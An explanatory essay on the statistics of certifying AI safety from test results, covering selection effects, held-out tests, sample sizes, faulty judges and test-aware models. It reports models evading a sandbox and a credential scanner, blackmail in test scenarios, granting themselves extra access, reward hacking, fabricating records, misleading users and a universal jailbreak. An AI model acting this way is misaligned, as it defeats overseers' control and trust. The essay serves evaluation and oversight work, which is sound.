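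If the approach is sound, 18% of systems are aligned and pass, and another 8% are misaligned and pass, for a total of 26%. If it is unsound, 10% pass and all of them are misaligned. When the very first system passes, the chance that it is aligned is 0.18/(0.26 + 0.10), or 50%, exactly as before. But each failure makes it more likely that the approach is unsound. After *f* failures, the chance that the next system to pass is aligned is

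$$\frac{0.18\times0.74^{f}}{0.26\times0.74^{f}+0.10\times0.90^{f}}$$

where 0.74 and 0.90 are the chances of failing the test under a sound and an unsound approach.

| Systems discarded before the pass | Chance that the approach is sound, before the next test | Chance that the passing system is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% |
| 4 | 31% | 38% |
| 9 | 15% | 21% |
| 19 | 2% | 4% |

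If the ideas succeeded independently, the last column would be 50% in every row. Nine failures in a row happen 23% of the time in this example, so they are not unusual. A developer that reports only the final pass would lead readers to believe the chance of alignment is 50%, when given the full record it is 21%.

The number of discarded systems is therefore part of the evidence, and the developer should report it along with the pass, counting any abandoned attempts. The developer should also describe how the attempts were related, because ten runs of nearly the same method provide much less independent evidence than ten different methods.

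Correlation also lowers the average chance that MacDermott's procedure produces an aligned system, from 50% to 35%. A developer that never gives up will eventually get a pass even if its approach is unsound, and that system will always be misaligned. If the approach is sound, 69% of the systems that pass are aligned. The 35% averages over both possibilities. Training against an easily evaded test would still produce an aligned system only 10% of the time, so discarding systems that fail is still better.

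The developer can do better by deciding in advance when to stop. If it allows at most five attempts, 45% of the systems that pass are aligned, but there is a 41% chance that all five fail and it has nothing to release. Five failures would be a reason to look for a new approach, which is more useful than a sixth attempt with the old one.

### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

Developers rarely discard a large model, because training one is expensive. In MacDermott's example only 18% of systems pass, so the developer would have to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. Repairing a failed system costs less, but it is closer to training on the test. Suppose the developer repairs each failed system once and tests it again, and 10% of the repairs make the system pass without changing whether it is aligned. The share of aligned systems among those that pass falls from 50% to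 35%. If half the repairs have this effect, the share falls to 16%.

A 2025 dispute concerned this middle ground. In May, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The writer nostalgebraist read the card as describing a loop in which Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots, used the results to guide training, and released a model once enough tests came out well. Any model from such a loop will pass most of the tests, so nostalgebraist argued that passing is weak evidence of alignment.

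Two kinds of bad model could pass the tests. One would recognize the tests and behave well in order to be released. The other would have learned to behave well in the tested situations but not elsewhere. The second kind could also get through by luck, which is the winner's curse again, with snapshots as the candidates. The released model might be the first snapshot to pass but have the same tendencies as the ones that failed.

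The outside testing also didn't cover the final model. Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, examined an early snapshot and found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic expected that the final model would have done better. nostalgebraist doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly misaligned, but complained that the card provided little of the reason for that doubt. nostalgebraist's proposed remedy included tests that Anthropic would run only on the final model, as a condition of release, and another outside assessment at that point.

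Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. One said the loop was a poor description of most of their work. They had mainly searched for new inputs that made the model misbehave, instead of running a fixed set of tests, and they hadn't iterated very hard against the results. They had recorded some problems without trying to fix them directly. For example, when the model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, the team didn't understand why. The only specific fix available was to train on near-copies of the scenario, which they rejected as too narrow, so they relied on general efforts to improve the model's character.

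The same co-author conceded that the description was accurate for some ordinary behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, which is what the invented developer tests. The co-author also conceded that searching for new inputs only postpones the problem, because a developer that keeps repairing a model until its best searches find nothing has still fitted the model to those searches. The co-author later had to correct the reply, which first said that nobody had tried to reduce the model's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative. There had been some attempt, though it probably had little effect. If a co-author can misremember which problems the team tried to fix, outsiders need a written record of those attempts.

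The other co-author said that the team had not completely separated training from testing. It had not reserved any test for the end, but it had given less weight to tests whose results had influenced training. The co-author also found the earlier snapshots reassuring, because a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development. That is a reasonable argument for looking at the whole sequence of snapshots. But an early snapshot did do badly in Apollo's tests, and later, better results can't show by themselves whether training removed the tendency to deceive or taught the model to hide it.

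Both co-authors said that the assessment was not a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main argument for releasing Claude Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, whatever its intentions. Critics replied that this did not answer the objection to the method, and that the method would matter more as models became more capable. Their point is fair, although the disclaimer does change what readers should conclude about this release. In October 2025 Anthropic piloted a fuller risk assessment. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that its deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a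 research organization that evaluates AI models.

Searching for new inputs also has a selection problem. In a later report on scenarios that provoke bad behavior, Anthropic warns that the scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was searching against. A different model may misbehave less often in them because it is better aligned, or because nobody has yet found the version of the scenario that would provoke it. A developer that reruns last year's scenarios on this year's model could therefore see less misbehavior even if the new model is no better aligned.

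### How Anthropic separates its tests from its repairs

By April 2026, Anthropic had described a more explicit separation in its *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview. The document uses "Goodharting" to mean that a model does well on an alignment test in a narrow way that doesn't reflect its behavior in comparable situations. Anthropic recognizes that this can happen without direct training on the test if developers repeatedly adjust a model in response to the test results and have many adjustments to choose from.

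Its safeguard has three parts, modeled on the usual division of data in machine learning:

1. The outer layer consists of monitoring during training, alignment audits and monitoring after deployment. Anthropic says that it doesn't train on these, or check possible repairs against them while developing the repairs.
2. When the outer layer reveals a problem, staff build a simple, fixed test that recreates it. They use this development test to compare possible repairs.
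3. The training data for the repair come from a third source, which differs from both the outer layer and the development test.

If the training data don't resemble the test, a model has to pass by applying what it learned from different situations rather than by memorizing the tested ones. MacDermott's third premise is then less of a threat, because the repair doesn't push the model toward whatever small change would satisfy the test.

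Anthropic found that its models refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to stylistic features of the prompts and an imbalance between two kinds of training data, then corrected the imbalance without training on safety research requests. A repair for blackmail took several months and used data very unlike the blackmail test. Anthropic chose not to repair some other behaviors, such as whistleblowing, because it hadn't studied their causes closely enough.

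During a trial inside Anthropic, early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes gave themselves more access than they should have, or took destructive shortcuts, when doing complex real work. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalized such behavior. It says it designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and from the internal work where the problems had appeared, and that it didn't adjust them in response to any test results. The tasks didn't reward finishing the job, so a model had nothing to gain in them by misbehaving more discreetly. In some tasks, the misbehavior had already happened when the model took over, and the model had to admit it and avoid making things worse.

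The outer layer is not strictly a held-out test. Anthropic acknowledges that it acts on what these methods reveal, so they affect training indirectly. After staff repair a problem found there, the next clean result comes from a model they changed because of an earlier result. nostalgebraist anticipated this difficulty in 2025, arguing that a test that blocks a release will almost always lead to a repair and so become part of development. As with any reused test, the amount of influence depends on how often this happens and how much each result reveals. Anthropic's public account of the separation doesn't give the number of repairs that began in the outer layer, or of versions that it tried and rejected.

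Anthropic also disclosed an error in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its actions. In about 8% of episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the model's written reasoning. The error affected office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Researchers read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If rewards depend on that reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make it less useful as evidence. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. Some of the example transcripts used earlier in training had also passed through filters that could read the reasoning in them.

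The same error affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 had been that there was little significant risk of contamination or Goodhart's law. The error shows that a developer's rules for separating training from testing can fail by accident, though it doesn't prove the report's claim wrong.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of Mythos Preview having overfitted its alignment tests was low. This is Anthropic's account of its own practice. The design is sensible and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the error, but outsiders can't check from the document whether staff followed the rules.

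Anthropic had a Claude model review part of its August 2026 risk report and published the criticisms, which it called fair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review found that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. This is a reason for caution about the April account, which also relied on excluding test data from training, by filtering out public test sets that carry a distinctive marker text. A developer that claims to have excluded test data should therefore search the final training data for its test cases and publish what it finds.

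## How much evidence is enough to certify a system after selection?

Suppose the hypothetical developer has kept its test requests out of its training data. Under the prior worth 200 tests, its experience with similar candidates counts as 4 failures in 200 requests. The chosen chatbot failed 4 of 500 requests in the selection test and 10 of 500 in the held-out test. Combining all this takes only addition:

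$$\frac{4+4+10}{200+500+500}=\frac{18}{1200}=1.5\%$$

This is the posterior mean, and the 95% upper bound is 2.12%. The true rate has about a 9% chance of being above the 2% limit, and the developer can accept only a 5% chance, so the claim fails narrowly.

### What the combined figure assumes

The same chatbot gets quite different bounds depending on which evidence the developer counts:

| Evidence | Estimate | 95% upper bound |
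|---|---|---|
| Held-out test alone | 2.0% | 3.37% |
| Both tests, no prior | 1.4% | 2.18% |
| Both tests and the 200-test prior | 1.5% | 2.12% |
| Both tests and the 1,000-test prior | 1.7% | 2.20% |
| Both tests and a 1,000-test prior with a mean of 1.2% | 1.3% | 1.74% |

The held-out result assumes only that the candidate was frozen and that the requests were fresh, independent, and drawn from the right population. The combined calculation also assumes that both tests sampled the same population, that the chatbot didn't change between them, and that the prior correctly describes how candidates differ.

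Without a prior, the developer shouldn't count the selection test at all, because nothing corrects for the luck that probably helped the chatbot win it.

With 1,000 actual results, the weight of the prior matters less than it did before the held-out test, and the claim fails under both the 200-test and the 1,000-test prior. The mean of the prior still matters a great deal. The last row of the table bases the prior on the six candidates with a stricter filter, which averaged 1.2%, and under that prior the chatbot passes. The developer therefore has to choose its comparison group before the held-out test.

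The combined method is also much more lenient than the held-out test alone. With the 200-test prior, the developer could have certified this chatbot with up to 8 failures in the held-out test, instead of 4. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly 2% has 8 or fewer failures 33% of the time, but 4 or fewer only 2.8% of the time. So if the prior is wrong, the combined method can lose most of the protection that the held-out test alone would have given.

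The held-out result is the better basis for a certificate because outsiders can check its assumptions more easily. The combined estimate is useful for decisions that don't need a guarantee, such as whether to test this chatbot further. Further testing is probably worthwhile here. If the chatbot failed at most 7 of another 500 fresh requests, the combined upper bound would fall below 2%. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1.5% would meet that limit about half the time.

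If the prior is right, the developer can extend the test as often as it likes, because a correct posterior doesn't depend on when the testing stops. If the developer relies on the held-out tests alone, each extension gives the system another chance to pass by luck, so the developer has to set a limit on the overall error rate in advance and count each extension against it.

### How many fresh tests?

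The smallest test that can support a claim is one with no failures. These are the numbers of independent fresh requests that give a 95% upper bound at or below the limit:

| Limit on the failure rate | Requests needed with no failures | Requests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 947 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The minimum is tempting because it is cheap, but a good system will often fail such a test. If a chatbot's true failure rate is half the limit, it gets through without a failure only 22% of the time, and this is the same in every row. Even a chatbot ten times better than the limit fails about a quarter of the time. A larger test allows some failures, so an ordinary amount of bad luck no longer sinks a safe system. For the 2% limit:

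| Fresh requests | Failures allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | At 1% | At 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0 | 47% | 22% | 11% |
| 500 | 4 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 99.8% | 79% | 27% |
| 2,000 | 29 | over 99.9% | 98% | 48% |
| 5,000 | 83 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 84% |

A system that fails 1% of the time therefore needs roughly 1,000 fresh requests for an 80% chance of meeting the 2% requirement. The invented developer's 500 requests were enough only for a candidate that fails much less often. In every row, the chance of certifying a system whose failure rate is at or above the limit is at most 5%, so a small test mostly hurts the developer, who loses good candidates.

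The number of tests needed depends mainly on the gap between the true rate and the limit. A chatbot with a true rate of 1.5% needs several thousand requests because it is so close to the 2% limit. Strict limits require many tests even when the true rate is well below the limit. The developer would need about 20,000 requests to have the same 80% chance of showing that a system with a true rate of 0.05% meets a limit of 0.1%.

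All these figures assume independent requests. If the requests came in families of 25 related prompts, as in Kaur's example, the developer would need about 3,400 of them to match 1,000 independent ones.

Statistics can't determine whether 2% is a good limit. A service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day could comply with 2,000 of them and still meet that limit.

### Which way does luck push the claim?

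A chatbot picked for having the fewest failures looks safer than it is, and a model looks more capable than it is when evaluators report the strongest of many attempts to draw out a dangerous ability.

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model fails most of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The developer tries 20 setups, and the model's true success rate with each is 10%. The best of the 20 scores will average about 16%. This overestimate is a cautious error if the developer claims that the model succeeds less than 20% of the time, because it makes the claim harder to support.

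But the developer may have searched badly. If a setup that nobody tried would raise the success rate to 30%, the 16% is far too low, even if lucky scores inflated it. In this case, the effort put into the search matters more than the correction for luck.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) ties the effort an evaluation requires to the kind of claim it is meant to support. It distinguishes claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it compares with other models. A claim about ability requires the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably build, including the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, tracks its work and lets it retry after an error. A comparison requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for every model, and either one shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand.

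The gap between a weak and a strong search can be large. When the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a result as a lower bound on the model's ability. A lower bound can be enough to show that a model is dangerous, but not that it is harmless.

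Claims about safeguards have the same structure, with attacks in place of setups. In tests of GPT-5.5, experts at the UK institute found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content for all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used OpenAI's coding tool to build a harness that kept applying the pattern throughout a conversation. The invented developer's bound of 2% or 3% applies to plain requests, so we could infer little from it about a user with a tool like this.

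An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. At a dollar per attempt and a 1% success rate, that is $100. Testing with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate how likely or serious an attack is.

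| Claim | Result the developer keeps | Effect of luck | Effect of a weak search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot rarely complies with harmful requests | Lowest failure rate of many candidates | Looks too safe | Fewer good candidates to choose from |
| The model can't perform a dangerous task | Highest score of many setups | Looks too capable | Looks too harmless |
| The safeguards withstand expert attackers | Most successful of many attacks | Safeguards look too weak | Safeguards look too strong |
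| Model A outperforms model B | Best of many setups for A, a single setup for B | Favors A | Favors whichever model the setup suits |

Selection can bias scores in both directions within one project. If a developer has several checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest score for hacking ability, luck makes that model look too harmless. If each checkpoint's score was the highest from many setups, luck also pushes the scores up. The two errors may partly cancel, but the developer has no reason to expect them to cancel exactly. The developer can freeze the chosen checkpoint and run a strong search for the best setup again on fresh tasks.

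### When real use differs from the test

Shrinkage and fresh tests both correct for luck in drawing the test cases. They don't help if the cases come from the wrong population.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an experimental model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI gave some employees access to it and monitored its use. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests hadn't caught, and OpenAI paused access.

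In one incident, the company asked the model to improve a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service. The benchmark's instructions said to submit results to a public site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published its work on the public site. Earlier models had given up at this point.

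In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when the code ran. It wrote openly that this was to get past the scanner.

A larger sample of short tasks probably wouldn't have revealed this behavior, because the model needed time to keep trying. Even without any change in a model's character, longer tasks create more opportunities for failure. Suppose each step of a task has an independent 0.1% chance of an unwanted action. A task with *n* steps then contains at least one with probability

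$$1-0.999^{n}$$

If a system has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, independently of the other steps, its chance of failing at least once is about 1% over 10 steps and 63% over 1,000. A developer that measured the 1% precisely, on a fresh test and with no selection, would still be wrong to apply it to long tasks. A claim about a failure rate therefore has to state its unit, such as a request, a conversation or a day of autonomous work.

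OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. OpenAI checked the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor.

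This replay is good evidence about known failures but weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these. The company also found that improvement on the new tests led to safer behavior in actual use, which supports the approach, but it published no figures. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that developers also need limited releases, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model.

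Drawing test cases from real use narrows the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes taking past conversations, removing identifying details and having several models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses. These cases are more varied than invented ones and harder to recognize as tests, though errors in the simulated responses can still reveal that they are tests. They also come from past users, who may not resemble those of the next product.

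Rare failures need a different approach, since ordinary use may not produce one for months. OpenAI gives AI agents a large budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and making up records to replace lost data without telling the user. Such a search can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives no failure rate, because the agents looked for bad cases instead of drawing cases at random. If they find nothing, the strength of that result depends on how hard they searched.

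### Faulty scoring

A fresh test counts what the judge reports, and the judge may be wrong. Let *s* be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly marks as harmful. A chatbot with a true failure rate *p* then has an apparent rate of

$$p_{\text{apparent}}=s\,p+f(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge misses half the harmful responses and never raises a false alarm. A chatbot that truly fails 2.5% of requests then appears to fail 1.25%. It passes the hypothetical developer's 500-request test about 25% of the time, and a 5,000-request test more than 99% of the time. The larger test makes false certification almost certain because it estimates the apparent failure rate more precisely, and that rate is too low. People can detect the problem by re-marking a random sample of the responses, including many that the judge accepted.

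A scoring error in a test of ability can favor a claim or count against it. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete, at a given level of reliability, tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The uncorrected estimate would have been misleading in an advertisement but cautious in an argument that the model couldn't do long tasks.

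Other faults make a model look less capable than it is, which is dangerous when the test is used to claim that the model can't do something. A task may be impossible because a file is missing, or a correct answer may require a detail that wasn't in the instructions. A model may also refuse a hacking task that it could have completed. OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many results were affected by refusals, and to check samples for these problems every time they run a test. If a model refuses 30 of 100 tasks and fails the other 70, only those 70 provide evidence about its hacking ability.

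### Systems that recognize the test

A chatbot may also behave differently because it recognizes the test. If it identifies half the test requests as tests and refuses all of those, this affects the failure count in the same way as a judge missing half the failures. Writing new requests doesn't help if the chatbot can recognize those too.

Many current models can tell test material from real use. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.8 to do this, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 4.7.

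A model's recognition that it is being tested doesn't prove that its scores are wrong. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. It answered correctly anyway. But when Apollo read the model's reasoning, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are reassuring, but the model showed signs of suspecting a test so often that it is hard to know what it would have done if it had believed the threat.

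In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. But its estimate of how often they would misbehave was wrong, and a certificate with a numerical limit depends on that estimate.

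The size and direction of this error can also change from one model to the next. OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A developer that measured the gap between tests and use last year therefore can't correct this year's scores by subtracting the same number of points.

### Errors that all the tests share

Developers usually support a safety claim with several kinds of tests, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works well only if the tests tend to fail for different reasons.

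In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute consider a plan in which AI agents do much of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. In their example, the agents produce ten papers, each of which finds evidence that the new system isn't scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Treated as independent, the papers make scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they can all be misleading.

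Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and the developer runs ten tests. A safe system passes all of them, while an unsafe one has a 30% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system passes all ten with probability 0.3<sup>10</sup>, or about 6 in a million, so a clean record makes the developer almost certain that the system is safe.

Now add a 10% chance that the tests share a flaw that lets every unsafe system pass. The probability that an unsafe system passes all ten becomes

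$$0.1+0.9\times0.3^{10}\approx0.1$$

After ten passes, the chance that the system is unsafe is about 9%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would leave it there. If the developer instead used two different kinds of test, five of each, and each kind had an independent 10% chance of a hidden flaw, the chance would fall to about 1%, so using a second kind of test helps much more here than adding tests of the first kind.

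In practice, nobody knows the chance of a shared flaw or which tests would share it. Bowkis and colleagues trace these flaws to AI agents with the same weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and research that uses the same methods and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers that use the same technique, but others appear only when the system changes. For example, if a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't becomes doubtful at once.

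AI judges already make shared blind spots a practical concern. Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Opus 4.8 covered about 2,600 sessions, but Claude models also did the probing and scoring. If all Claude models share a blind spot, the audit won't reveal it, even with that many sessions.

Selection can make shared errors harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI systems to do research that wins human approval will leave in the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to notice. This resembles the winner's curse, with papers selected for approval rather than chatbots for test scores, except that another reviewer with the same weaknesses wouldn't expose the error.

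They suggest borrowing tools from established safety engineering, including Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams that show how each uncertain claim depends on the others. These diagrams can include only the dependencies that someone has thought of, but the developer would have to state whether ten results count as ten pieces of evidence or as something closer to one.

### What OpenAI's training guidelines ask of tests

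A failure rate from testing can support only one step of a safety case. Other steps have to show that the test resembled real use and that the scoring worked.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work toward and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior can emerge at each level of capability.

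Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognize tests and set thresholds beyond which training can't continue. They should also keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, which graders at Anthropic saw by accident. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, lists other measurement headings, including fixed alignment tests, backtesting and worst-case stress tests.

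These requirements address several problems that shrinkage and fresh samples can't fix. A threshold for test recognition is especially useful because it can disqualify a result that looks good. Neither summary mentions a minimum sample size, a confidence level or a count of rejected versions, all of which a certifier would need to judge a reported failure rate. The guidelines also cover only training, so a developer would need a separate argument for releasing the finished system.

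According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. Each review gives OpenAI another chance to reject a model, which is desirable, but it also means that a released model has survived several rounds of selection.

### What a certifier should ask for

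A certifier who receives only "10 failures in 500" can calculate a bound but can't tell whether the bound is valid. Four more pieces of information would let the certifier check the claim.

The developer should report every version it tested for this purpose, including those it abandoned halfway, and how they are related. If the selection test is the only evidence, the number of candidates determines the outcome in the invented developer's case, because the upper bound is 1.82% for a single candidate but 2.69% for the best of 20.

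Thezvi, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model had misled users about its actions and gone ahead with tasks without permission. Rejecting it was the right use of a test, but OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further, so anyone assessing a later model from that base should know how many versions failed before it.

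The certifier needs to know the developer's selection rule, including which scores it used, how it weighed safety against usefulness, and what made it stop. Choosing the best of 20 candidates calls for a different calculation from choosing the first to pass. Outsiders shouldn't have to guess at the stopping rule, as nostalgebraist did for Claude Opus 4. If the developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it should also report the setups, budget and number of retries used in the search for that ability, and whether performance was still improving when the search ended.

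If the claim uses a prior, the developer should report its mean, its weight, the systems it comes from and the date the developer fixed it, along with the bound under other reasonable priors. For the invented chatbot, reporting these details would show that the argument is about whether the stricter filter makes those six candidates a separate group. An assessor who distrusts every available prior can use the held-out test alone, or ask for the worst-case calculation of conservative Bayesian inference.

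The use history of the held-out set should list each run on the held-out cases, which version was tested, who saw the results and in how much detail, and what the developer changed afterwards. It should also say where the cases came from and whether a search of the training data found copies. These details show whether the set still counts as held out or has become development material.

The developer should keep this record as it works, because someone who writes the history after seeing the result can leave out inconvenient attempts without meaning to deceive. The certifier should also see the raw outcomes, with repeated attempts and related requests labelled, so it can count independent cases and regrade a sample.

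Outsiders need access to a company's internal records to check any of this. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. The four organizations can get checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and discussions with the staff responsible, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will also receive records of changes made during training, which could help it reconstruct how OpenAI responded to earlier results. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

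Apollo plans to publish two reports that explain its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can tell readers how a removal affects what they can judge. If Apollo removed the number of rejected versions, readers could not tell whether a reported bound of 1.82% should have been 2.69%.
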